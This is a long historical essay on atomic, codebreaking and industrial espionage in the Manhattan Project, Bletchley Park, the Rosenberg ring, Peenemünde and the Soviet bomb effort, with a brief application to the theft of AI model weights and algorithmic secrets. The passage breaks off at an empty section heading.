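Arthur Adams, an experienced Soviet intelligence officer, had made contacts at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago by early 1944. The FBI found out in April, and the laboratory dismissed the employees involved. According to Klehr and Haynes, agents saw Adams with Clarence Hiskey, one of the laboratory's scientists. A secret search of Adams's New York apartment turned up espionage equipment and notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. One of the dismissed employees, a reserve officer, had by then gone on active duty in northern Canada with classified papers in his baggage. Security officials had the papers confiscated and sent him to the Pacific, where he could not pass on what he knew. Adams secretly left the country.

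The Army's history treats these cases as established espionage. The Joint Committee more cautiously put the charges against Hiskey and the Berkeley suspects under the heading "Charges not proven in a court of law". Dismissing or drafting a suspect stopped the flow of information quickly but left the evidence untested.

The Chevalier affair began with a report by Oppenheimer, not with surveillance. He at first refused to name the supposed go-between, Haakon Chevalier, who taught Romance languages at Berkeley. The university dismissed Chevalier soon after Oppenheimer named him. The National Counterintelligence Center considers it unlikely that he passed on any classified information. The affair probably did more lasting damage to Oppenheimer, whose delay in naming his friend counted against him at his 1954 hearing.

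The successes at Berkeley and Chicago help explain why the official historians mistakenly believed that no substantial amount of information had leaked. That belief was not absurd for the cases they knew about, but watching consulates and party organisers exposes the spies who have contact with them, and the historians had no comparable way to learn about the others. Groves had become less certain by the time he gave secret testimony to Congress after the war. Asked whether the Soviet effort had worked, he said, "I imagine that it was successful to a certain degree", according to Time.

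### Los Alamos and the couriers

General Groves's security forces read the mail and listened to telephone calls but "caught not one spy at Los Alamos," Wellerstein writes. The Los Alamos cases came to light between 1949 and 1955. In the Army's account, the project's agents learned of the spying there in late summer 1945, but that date is too early. The defection in Ottawa that September exposed May, who worked in Canada.

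Couriers were a large part of the reason so few spies were caught. Weapons scientists and Soviet officials were both under watch, and a meeting between them would have stood out. A courier could meet each separately without attracting much notice. The most important courier was Harry Gold, an American chemist who had worked for the Soviet Union since the mid-1930s. Wellerstein thinks Gold did it mainly for approval and friendship. Gold met Fuchs in New York, Boston and Santa Fe and took his papers to Anatoli Yakovlev, a Soviet intelligence officer whose official job was vice-consul in New York.

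Relatives also helped to recruit and connect the spies. Julius Rosenberg, who also ran a ring that stole military electronics, recruited his brother-in-law, Greenglass, through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Because of compartmentalisation, Greenglass, a machinist, did not know that he was working on an atomic bomb until Ruth told him, and she had learned it from the people recruiting him for Soviet intelligence. Seborer's go-between was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer and an old college friend of Seborer's eldest brother.

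The Soviet Union also used compartmentalisation, and its one serious lapse was to have Gold collect papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass on a single trip west. After Fuchs described his courier to the FBI, agents arrested Gold in May 1950, and Gold led them to Greenglass within weeks. Hall had a different courier, Lona Cohen, so Gold could tell the FBI nothing about him.

### How Venona exposed Fuchs

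Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's atomic research centre. Security officials had at least three chances to look at him again.

According to Time's *SPIES*, Fuchs's name was in a notebook among the papers from the Canadian spy case, but for a long time nobody recognised its significance. In late 1946 Harwell's security officer told MI5 he was concerned about Fuchs. MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with the Soviet Union. In November 1947 the American Atomic Energy Commission cleared him, about two weeks after the British asked, to attend a conference about which atomic secrets the three wartime partners could publish.

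The breakthrough came from Soviet cables that American codebreakers had been working on since 1943. The Soviet cipher was secure as long as its users never repeated a page of the random key, but some pages had been issued twice, which let the codebreakers read parts of many messages. Several messages from 1944 described meetings between Gold and a source code-named REST, later CHARLES. One concerned a report by the British scientists in New York, written by Fuchs, on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the uranium needed for a bomb.

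Investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, and the FBI and British intelligence identified Fuchs in August 1949, according to a memorandum by the American codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950). They still had no case to bring against him, because neither government would reveal in court that it could read the cables. MI5 had been opening Fuchs's mail and listening to his telephone since July but had learned nothing incriminating.

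MI5 therefore needed a confession. Fuchs's father had accepted a university post in East Germany, which gave an MI5 interrogator, William Skardon, an excuse for a series of friendly talks with Fuchs about security. In December 1949 Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew about the spying. Fuchs denied it, but confessed in January 1950. The National Archives in London, which holds the MI5 files, notes that the conviction rested solely on this confession and that the investigation "produced no evidence of his espionage".

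The decrypted cables also pointed to Hall, and by the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what he had done. But it had no witness or usable document, and he was no longer doing weapons work, so it left him alone. Seborer had already disappeared into the Soviet bloc when Needleman confided in a fellow Communist, Jack Childs, who was an FBI informant. The FBI investigated discreetly, because an obvious inquiry could have led Needleman to suspect Childs.

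### Testing the explanations

A shortage of talent explains fairly well why the project admitted Fuchs. Peierls had few alternatives, and almost all the American scientists believed that the bomb would have taken longer without their British and Canadian colleagues. The shortage is a weaker explanation for the soldiers, because the project could probably have replaced a machinist or an electronics assistant within weeks, even though technicians were also scarce.

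The Joint Committee also blamed the alliance with the Soviet Union, since the project spent much of its security effort on keeping out German, Italian and Japanese agents. But the Americans were pursuing Soviet espionage at Berkeley by early 1943, and they never found any Axis espionage. The alliance probably mattered more because it made Communist sympathies look less disqualifying in vetting and let the spies tell themselves that they were helping a friend.

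Divided responsibility for security gets too much of the blame for the failure to catch spies. The committee's staff stressed that the FBI was not responsible for vetting the project's staff during the war. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, told Congress that nobody had notified him about Fuchs, according to the newspaper report *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*. Hoover was speaking a few days after Fuchs's arrest and had an interest in saying this. The FBI could have found out little on its own about Fuchs, who had lived in Germany and Britain. It would have had a better chance with Greenglass and Seborer, whose political connections were in New York.

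Fuchs and May gained access because officials relied on another country's clearance. If the Americans had asked to see the evidence on Fuchs, they would probably have learned of MI5's doubts and the Gestapo report about him. Groves might still have accepted him, since in July 1943 he had cleared Oppenheimer, whose Communist associations were much better documented.

Free discussion at Los Alamos increased what a scientist could take out, though it did not let anyone in. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr 2020), a study by a historian at the laboratory, compares Fuchs with Seborer. As a member of the scientific staff, Fuchs attended meetings across the divisions and knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. Seborer was almost certainly not on the scientific staff, so the need-to-know rules limited him to what his job required, chiefly the circuit that set off the detonators.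 These rules did restrict technicians, but they had gaps. Staff could leave safes open while an authorised person was watching them, and Greenglass testified to learning far more than his duties called for. If the same rules had applied to Fuchs, the Soviet Union would not have gained a broad view of the laboratory from him, though he would still have known about gaseous diffusion and the theory of the bomb from his own work.

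So each case called for a different measure:

- Fuchs and May: an American review of the evidence behind the British clearances.
- Greenglass and Seborer: a proper inquiry into their political ties and those of their families.
- Koval: a check on where he had been living in the 1930s.
- Hall: probably nothing at the hiring stage. Narrower access would have limited the damage, and catching his courier might have ended it.

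Background checks strict enough to exclude Seborer because of his family would also have excluded Oppenheimer and many loyal people from left-wing families in New York.

### How common were spies at Los Alamos?

Four people who worked at Los Alamos during the war are known to have spied. Taking 2,000 as a rough figure for the laboratory's staff, that is

$$\frac{4}{2{,}000} = 2 \text{ per thousand},$$

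or about one person in 500. This is probably too high. The staff grew well beyond 2,000 by the end of the war, and people came and went, so the number who ever worked there was higher still. If 4,000 people passed through, the rate falls to one per thousand. Chance matters too when the count is so small. Treating the four spies as a random draw from some underlying rate, and keeping 2,000 as the headcount, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 5 per thousand. Undiscovered spies would push the true rate up, and it took until 2019 for the fourth name to become public.

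The rate was much lower across the whole effort than at Los Alamos. The Joint Committee estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian work, so the six known spies represent 0.03 per thousand participants. Part of the difference may reflect how closely investigators and historians have studied Los Alamos, but Soviet intelligence also concentrated on people with valuable information.

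The committee thought that only a few hundred people in the three countries could have given away sweeping and vital information. Fuchs certainly belonged to that group, and May and Hall arguably did. If the group numbered 300, these three spies made up 1 percent of it, about 300 times the rate for the project as a whole.

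## How much does stolen research help the state that receives it?

Soviet spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material on the atomic bomb, according to the study *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. A CIA review of a book about Fuchs calls that test "the direct result" of the spying. Most historians think the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the spying, but a year or two later.

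### What the Soviet project did with the material

The first important theft had almost no effect. In autumn 1941 an agent in London sent Moscow the conclusions of the MAUD committee, the British group that had judged a uranium bomb feasible. Nobody acted on them, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet police and intelligence services, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project only in September 1942, after separate news of German work on the bomb.

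The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, read the British report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. He could not tell his colleagues about the spying. According to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he instead proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in seminars, and the others then did their own work on them. Wellerstein says that Soviet scientists never entirely trusted the stolen material and redid all the work independently. The material helped Kurchatov decide what to investigate and gave him results to compare with his own.

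The most valuable stolen information concerned plutonium. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates two pieces of it to March 1943, when the Soviet project learned that a reactor could run on unenriched uranium and that it would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Later, Fuchs and Hall each supplied the design for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it sustains a chain reaction. The spies also sent data on isotope separation, which extracts the rare uranium-235 needed for a uranium bomb, and another source, Russell McNutt, provided plans of the plant at Oak Ridge.

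Stalin chose to follow the American route to the atomic bomb because he thought it the fastest and most reliable. The Soviet project's leaders also had reason to be cautious, as they had grounds to think they would be executed if the first test failed. The device they exploded in 1949 was "virtually identical" to the design the Americans had tested in New Mexico in July 1945, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history.

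### How much time the spying saved

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs alone had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Later estimates for all the spies together are similar. OSTI, drawing on Holloway's book and a history based on KGB files, puts the gain at 12 to 18 months or more. Ord gives one to two years as the usual range and notes that the historian Richard Rhodes favours two.

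Rhodes's main reason is that the Soviet project learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the Americans made it public. That gave the project a 29-month head start, but at the time it had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. A couple of years' work by so small a group would have saved less time than that in the huge programme that followed Hiroshima, so this argument seems to support a saving of two years at most.

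Soviet physicists were also skilled enough to have worked out much of the stolen research themselves. By 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Holloway thinks the project could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly. Wellerstein is reluctant to put a figure on the time saved, because it is hard to say how much time a document saves someone who then repeats the work. Agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, since later writers rely on the same few histories.

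Even a one-year delay could have mattered, because the Korean War began in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test. By the usual estimates, the test would have come after the war started without the spying.

### Uranium and construction

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Britain and the United States had set out to control the world's supply and already held about 90 per cent of the high-grade ore. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany then found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov said saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. This one find may therefore have saved about as much time on the reactor as historians credit the spies with saving on the whole bomb. In 1946 prospectors found large uranium deposits in the mountains of the Soviet zone of Germany.

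Stolen plans could spare Soviet engineers some false starts, but they could not replace the mining and construction that occupied most of the project's workforce. Official figures for 1951, cited by Holloway, put that workforce at more than 600,000 people, with about half mining or prospecting for uranium and a third in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made the uranium-235 and plutonium. The American project had a similar balance. Isotope separation took about 60 per cent of its budget, according to Ord, and for the main method 89 per cent of the cost went on building the plant.

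The implosion design was especially useful because it suited the materials the Soviet Union had. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the country's poor uranium ore was adequate for making plutonium, whereas extracting enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium does not work in the simpler design, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The Western allies weakened their attempt to control uranium ore by failing to protect the implosion design.

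### The Smyth Report

Less than a week after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. It described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion and some other technical details. Officials thought the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. They also wanted to make clear what tens of thousands of former employees could and could not discuss.

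Groves approved the release of the Smyth Report because he considered the advanced technical details to be the real secrets. His critics thought the general outline would save a rival more time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who judges the critics "more right than wrong". The report showed how large the effort had been, which methods had worked and, by omission, which probably had not. Ord thinks the report was of relatively little use to the Soviet Union, because Soviet spies had already supplied much of the same information.

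Both views can be right, for different readers. Kurchatov learned little from the report, but because it was published he could give it to everyone, while he could show the spies' papers to hardly anyone. Gordin describes the report serving as a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers drafted into the project.

The censors did make one mistake that helped Soviet readers. They removed from the second edition a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the problem was important.

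### What documents cannot carry

Some of the knowledge in a weapons laboratory is tacit, meaning skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and the recollections of bomb designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They concluded that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to do something close to inventing them again.

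The Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated this kind of skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Many of the laboratory's staff worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes, which suggests that a competent physicist can work out a design without stolen research. But they never had to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to build a weapon.

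The usual way to transfer tacit knowledge is to move the people who have it. The Soviet Union took about 200 specialists from Germany. One of them, the chemist Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors and received the highest Soviet civilian honour after the 1949 test. Spies were less useful as recruits. Distrust limited what Koval and Seborer could contribute once they were in the Soviet bloc.

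When two spies who do not know about each other supply the same design, the receiving state can be more confident that the design is sound. This does not teach its engineers to machine plutonium, but if their copy fails, the fault is more likely to lie in the workmanship. Hall's material gave the Soviet project this check on Fuchs's, and made it less likely that the FBI had invented the design to mislead the Soviets. Physical samples also help, because engineers can measure them. Greenglass, for example, supplied part of the bomb's triggering mechanism.

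### East German industrial espionage

The Soviet bomb project is a single case, and nobody can observe how it would have gone without its spies. East Germany offers better statistical evidence, because the records of its foreign intelligence service survived. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses those records to estimate how two decades of theft from the West affected East German industry.

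The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, with keywords describing each one. Most informants supplied very little, with a median of four items each. A draft of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), explains how the researchers assigned the items to 16 industrial sectors and compared them with total factor productivity, the output that the amount of labour and capital does not account for. Their main equation was, in simplified form,

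$$g_{j,t+3}-g_{j,t}=\rho\,\frac{S_{j,t}}{Y_{j,t}}+\eta\,P_{j,t}-\theta\,g_{j,t}+\lambda_j+\pi_t+\varepsilon_{j,t}$$

Here $g$ is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity in sector $j$. $S$ is the number of items that arrived over the previous three years, $Y$ is East German output and $P$ is the difference in patenting between the two countries. The terms $\lambda$ and $\pi$ allow for lasting differences between sectors and for changes that affected every sector in a given year, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The estimated $\rho$ is negative, which means that the productivity gap narrowed after more stolen information arrived.

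To check whether spymasters had concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway, Glitz and Meyersson looked at changes in the supply of stolen material that the spymasters probably had not planned. One test used only informants who were already in place in 1970. Another used the loss of productive informants, who may have retired, changed jobs or feared exposure. Both tests gave larger effects than the main estimate. The stolen material also had no clear relationship with productivity in 18 other countries, which had not received it.

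The published study estimates that East German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. In the draft, West Germany was about 2.9 times as productive as East Germany in 1989, which puts East Germany at 35 per cent of the West German level, and a 13.3 per cent fall would have lowered that to 30 per cent. The draft estimated a fall of only about 6 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on modelling choices, though both versions find a gain.

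The theft also displaced East Germany's own research. In the draft, a one-standard-deviation rise in stolen information preceded a fall of about 0.16 patent applications per million euros of output, compared with an average of 0.31. The estimated productivity gain already accounts for this loss, so espionage still produced a net benefit over those two decades. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying that espionage is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader."

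### When theft pays

A state gains most from stolen research when it can almost do the work already. In the East German draft, the effect of stolen information was about twelve times as large in the sectors closest to the West German level as in those furthest behind, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. The Soviet Union had first-rate nuclear physicists, but in ordinary industry its stolen technology often led to dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). The state also needs the right materials, as the search for uranium showed.

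Stolen research also helps a state more when the valuable part of the secret is compact. East German evaluators rated only 2.8 per cent of items "very valuable", but these had by far the largest effect per item. A bomb design and the news that reactors make plutonium are both compact, whereas running a large factory depends heavily on equipment and habit.

A stolen secret is worth more in a race, where months count, and it has to be used before it goes out of date. East Germany had to keep stealing because the technology it had already taken kept ageing. It aimed far more of its spying at computers and electronics than at any other sector. According to the draft, the gap in that sector still widened from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989, but would have reached 562 per cent without espionage.

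The harm to the victim is a poor guide to how much the receiving state gains. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, compiled 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms, about four-fifths of them attributed to China. Revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years at firms that lost secrets, but not at firms that foiled the attempt. Yet Chinese exports in the affected industries showed no net gain. This result is less certain than the one for the victims, because Chinese exports rose in industries where the theft had failed, and export figures exclude any benefit to China's home market or armed forces. The sample also includes only detected cases.

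In AI, these conditions apply differently to model weights and algorithmic secrets. A thief with enough chips and competent engineers can run a stolen model without most of the skill that went into training it. But a better model may supersede it within months, and the weights reveal little about how to train the next one, though a good enough model could help with that research. An algorithmic secret can be a single idea and may improve several generations of the receiver's own models, but using it requires strong researchers and enough chips for training. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that judging which research directions are promising depends partly on tacit knowledge, and that stolen algorithmic ideas would matter less if progress comes mainly from building larger models. Stolen weights would therefore probably be most useful to a state that is well behind and wants a capable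 model at once, while algorithmic secrets would probably be most useful to a rival that is already close to the lead.

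## What happened in other secret programmes that grew quickly?

Codebreaking at Bletchley Park in Britain and military electronics in the United States grew at about the same time as the Manhattan Project. Both kept their main secrets from Germany but lost some of them to the Soviet Union. Dictatorships ran the German rocket programme and the Soviet bomb project and could use much harsher methods, but both programmes still leaked, often through people they had forced to work or brought in from abroad.

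### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park was the wartime headquarters of the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), which read the enciphered messages of Germany and its allies. GC&CS had about 200 staff when the war began and over 10,000 by December 1944, roughly three quarters of them women, according to *‘Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs’* (Smith, 2018). Another count puts the staff at just under 9,000 in January 1945. By the higher figure, the staff doubled about every eleven months for five years.

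GC&CS found its codebreakers and translators largely through acquaintances. Its head, Alastair Denniston, wrote to contacts at Oxford and Cambridge asking for "trustworthy men", and the Cambridge mathematician Gordon Welchman brought in his own students. Recruiters treated attendance at the right school and college as evidence of loyalty as well as ability. In 1938 Denniston was reluctant even to tell the University of London about vacancies "of a delicate nature". This network could not fill thousands of posts, and the women's naval service supplied many of the people who ran the codebreaking machines. According to BCS's *Recruitment and training*, recruiters still considered family background when choosing them, along with education and languages.

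A personal recommendation makes it harder for a stranger with a false history to get in, but it reveals little about what a person secretly believes. John Cairncross had a first-class degree from Cambridge and had come top in the entrance examinations for the home civil service and the Foreign Office. Both Denniston and Soviet recruiters had looked for talent at Cambridge. Soviet intelligence recruited Cairncross in 1936, soon after he joined the Foreign Office, according to the confession described in The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*. His Soviet controller later encouraged him to join GC&CS or MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and he moved to Bletchley in 1942.

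Physical security at Bletchley Park was poor. Sigint Historian's *Security at Bletchley Park* (2022), from the blog of the former GCHQ historian Tony Comer, describes an exercise in early 1943 in which the attackers removed a section of the fence with a spanner. Staff who had forgotten their passes borrowed colleagues' passes through the fence. Many of the cupboards for secret papers could be opened wide enough to put a hand in even when locked.

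GC&CS relied more on persuasion. From 1942 its senior security officer, Henry Hayward, lectured each batch of recruits a few days after they arrived and had them sign a declaration, mainly about how to answer everyday questions about their work. The lecture had three versions. Codebreaking staff learned what the organisation did, communications staff heard nothing about its methods, and messengers and caterers learned nothing about its purpose. Hayward periodically had all letters entering or leaving the area opened for about a week, but never found a serious breach. He handled careless talkers gently, which presumably made their colleagues more willing to report them. Few of the staff spoke publicly about their work for thirty years.

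None of this was likely to stop someone who had already decided to spy. Dividing the work did more, because it limited how many people had anything worth stealing. Comer guesses in *Personnel Security at Bletchley Park* (Sigint Historian, 2022) that at most 15 per cent of the staff turned intercepted messages into intelligence, and that possibly as few as 2 per cent created or handled the finished reports. With a staff of 10,000, that would be 1,500 and 200 people. Comer thinks the rules were excessive and made the organisation less efficient, but also hindered any other Soviet agents there.

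Cairncross was one of the few with good access. He worked in Hut 3, which turned German army and air force messages into reports, and he smuggled decrypts out in his trousers. Russian archives credit him with 5,832 documents between 1941 and 1945, including those from his other jobs. Popular accounts say his material helped the Red Army win the Battle of Kursk in July 1943. Comer calls the strongest version of this claim "risible", because each message held only a fragment of information and reached Moscow days or weeks late. Britain had also sent Stalin a disguised warning of the German plan through official channels. Stalin distrusted intelligence from unnamed sources, so the raw messages may have made that warning more believable, but this is a much smaller contribution than the popular accounts describe. Cairncross first told MI5 that the battle was Kharkov, not Kursk, according to Sigint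 Historian's *More Detail on Cairncross at Bletchley Park* (2025).

The more valuable secret he gave away was that Britain could break high-grade German ciphers and used machines to do it. Knowing this helped the Soviet Union judge how safe its own ciphers were. The disclosure also put the whole operation at risk, since Germany could have changed its ciphers if the news had leaked from Moscow.

MI5 first questioned Cairncross in 1951, after the diplomat Guy Burgess fled to Moscow and left behind papers with a note in Cairncross's handwriting. He resigned from the civil service, but MI5 lacked the evidence to charge him. He confessed in February 1964, 22 years after he arrived at Bletchley. *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (Markson, 2025) reports that he admitted to spying until 1951. In 1949 he had invited to lunch a former colleague who was by then at GCHQ,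 the successor to GC&CS, and asked how well the agency was doing against Soviet ciphers.

Secrecy also hid Bletchley from some of the people who were supposed to protect it. MI5 suspected Duncan Taylor, an air force officer, of Communist sympathies because he had married into a family of Soviet agents. A telephone tap recorded that he was "now in Bletchley", but MI5 did not follow this up. Comer thinks the MI5 officer who read the transcript probably didn't know what Bletchley was. There is no evidence that Taylor betrayed anything.

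### The Rosenberg group and the contractors

American military electronics work was spread across many sites and employers. The Army's Signal Corps ran its own laboratories and bought equipment from firms such as Western Electric, which did their own hiring. Before Julius Rosenberg recruited David Greenglass, who worked at Los Alamos, he had built a spy ring of engineers in this industry. *Tracking Julius Rosenberg’s Lesser Known Associates* (Usdin, 2005) follows two of them, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant.

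Security officials tried to divide the work by giving the components of a weapon to design teams at different institutions. But mass-producing the weapon required people who understood how the components fitted together, and at Western Electric these were manufacturing engineers such as Barr and Sarant. They held junior posts and attracted less scrutiny than senior scientists, yet they could see far more. Their managers even encouraged them to study weapons they were not working on, because experience from one project often helped with another. One of Barr's supervisors later told the FBI that the engineers in his department had "complete freedom of the plant".

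Barr and Sarant photographed more than 9,000 pages on over 100 weapons programmes, according to Alexander Feklisov, one of their Soviet case officers. Feklisov said the whole group supplied over 20,000 pages, plus a 12,000-page design manual for the first American jet fighter. He had some reason to exaggerate his agents' success, but other evidence supports part of his account. A Soviet cable from December 1944, which American codebreakers later read, reported that Sarant had handed over 17 drawings of an airborne radar. In 1949 the Soviet Union began mass-producing copies of the SCR-584, a radar that guided anti-aircraft guns. Barr had supplied its blueprints. In 1944 Rosenberg gave Feklisov a proximity fuze, which sets off a shell when it comes near its target, wrapped as a Christmas present.

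The material probably made little difference during the war, when Soviet factories were struggling to make enough basic weapons. It was much more useful afterwards, once the factories had the capacity to use it.

The FBI and the Army noticed the group's politics early. In the spring of 1941 the FBI gave the Army a file on Rosenberg, who was then inspecting equipment at weapons factories. His wife had signed a nominating petition for a Communist candidate, and the couple had shared a flat with open party members. The Army tried to dismiss him, but he denied any sympathy for Communism and a civil service panel believed him.

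Barr's signature was on a similar petition. The Signal Corps fired him in February 1942 and put him on a list of people the Army would not employ. More than 100 colleagues signed petitions on his behalf, though many removed their names when they learned why he had been fired. Within two weeks of his dismissal, he applied to Western Electric and said he had left the Signal Corps to look for a better job. The company did not check this with the Signal Corps, one of its main customers. Less than a month after the Army fired him as a security risk, Barr was working on some of its most secret radar. The FBI's New York office suspended its inquiry that July without finding out where he worked.

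In March 1944 the FBI obtained party membership records that listed Rosenberg, Barr and Sarant. Rosenberg did not lose his job until eleven months later. He told people that antisemitism was the reason, and Emerson Radio, the company from which he had stolen the proximity fuze, hired him almost at once. Barr joined Sperry Gyroscope in October 1946 to work on missile defence, and had been there for a year before the FBI answered Sperry's request for information about him.

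Usdin argues that simple reference checks would have stopped the group early. That is convincing for Barr, since one call to the Signal Corps would have exposed his lie. It's less certain for Rosenberg, because the review panel had heard the evidence against him in 1941 and cleared him.

The other mistake was to treat party members as possible troublemakers rather than possible spies. Once someone had lost a government job, officials did not ask what he had taken or follow him to his next employer. At Berkeley, by contrast, the Army had drafted the dismissed suspects where it could and kept watching them. When the FBI investigated Barr in 1947, it interviewed two of the three personal references on his job application and ignored the third, Julius Rosenberg.

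The ring collapsed in 1950, after Greenglass named Rosenberg. Barr had already moved to Europe, and Sarant escaped through Mexico. Unlike Koval and Seborer, they were very useful to the Soviet bloc in person. They designed an anti-aircraft computer in Czechoslovakia, based on systems they knew from America, and then worked on Soviet microelectronics. For a time Sarant ran institutes with more than 20,000 researchers. When the two men escaped, the United States lost their practical skill as well as the documents.

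### Peenemünde

The German army opened its rocket research centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1937. The programme received as much as 2 billion Reichsmarks, according to *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021). Thousands of people worked at the site, including forced labourers from occupied countries.

The first important leak about Peenemünde came from someone who did not work there. Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a physicist at the electrical company Siemens, opposed the Nazis. On a business trip to Oslo in November 1939, he wrote the British embassy two anonymous letters, which became known as the Oslo Report. They described several German weapons, some in service and some still in development, and named Peenemünde as a test site. Some British officials suspected a trick, but the details on German radar helped Britain develop countermeasures. The police arrested Mayer in 1943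 for other reasons and never discovered that he had written the letters.

More information came from the forced labourers. Léon-Henri Roth, a young Luxembourger whom the Germans had punished for starting a resistance cell, got letters about Peenemünde to his father. His information reached London, and MI6's official history lists a tip-off from forced labourers among several sources on the site. On the night of 17 August 1943, 596 British heavy bombers attacked Peenemünde.

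Background checks could hardly have helped against Roth, since the Germans already knew he was hostile. They had brought enemies into a secret site because they needed workers. Keeping labourers away from technical drawings did not solve the problem either, because Britain did not intend to copy the rocket. It needed the design less than it needed to know that the rocket existed and where to bomb it. After the raid, Germany moved rocket production underground and staffed it with concentration camp prisoners, which made it harder for anyone to get a message out.

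### The Soviet bomb project

The Soviet bomb project controlled its workers more tightly than any of the others. It grew from about 50 people in early 1943 to over 600,000 in 1951, and the state assigned people to it. The interior ministry, the MVD, ran the facilities. The weapons laboratory was in Sarov, a town that the authorities closed to outsiders in 1946, left off maps and called Arzamas-16. In 1947 they founded Ozyorsk, in the Urals, for the plant that made plutonium. Prisoners did much of the construction. Some scientists were also prisoners, and worked in laboratories called *sharashkas*, where conditions were usually much better than in an ordinary labour camp. One of these, Laboratory B, studied the effects of radiation and employed at least ten German prisoners of war.

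#### Why the CIA got the date wrong

This secrecy seemed to work. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Analysts repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

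The most probable date was therefore wrong by almost four years. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only a "few months". To get that figure, he had to count from the earliest possible date.

Soviet secrecy was only part of the reason. By 1948 almost no useful scientific information was leaving the country, so the analysts relied instead on estimates of how much uranium it had. They based these on prewar geological surveys, which did not include the deposits the Soviet Union was already mining in the Urals. The analysts also assumed that Soviet progress would follow the American timetable, and underestimated how much espionage, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb was possible would help.

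Analysts had better evidence but did not trust it. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. Total American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore. Shipping papers showed three railway wagons of it going to Elektrostal, where Nikolaus Riehl's German team was making the metal. The quantities implied that the Soviet Union could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided this was impossible because it did not fit the estimates of Soviet ore.

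Other information came from the Germans whom the project needed. In 1946 the physicist Adolf Krebs visited Elektrostal for a job interview. The Soviet authorities let him return to Berlin, where he crossed to the Western zone and described what he had seen. Four more physicists did much the same before the MVD tightened its controls. Several specialists wrote to their families from the same Moscow post office box, which revealed that they were working together, and Riehl sent a letter with an Elektrostal postmark.

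The Soviet Union hid its scientific progress well, but failed to hide its suppliers, some of its foreign staff and its 1949 atomic test. On 3 September 1949, an American aircraft on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska collected the evidence that exposed the test. In the mid-1950s, the CIA learned much more by interviewing scientists and technicians who had worked in the Soviet bloc (National Security Archive, 2018). One had seen the 1955 explosion that analysts later identified as the first Soviet test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb.

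#### The price of Soviet secrecy

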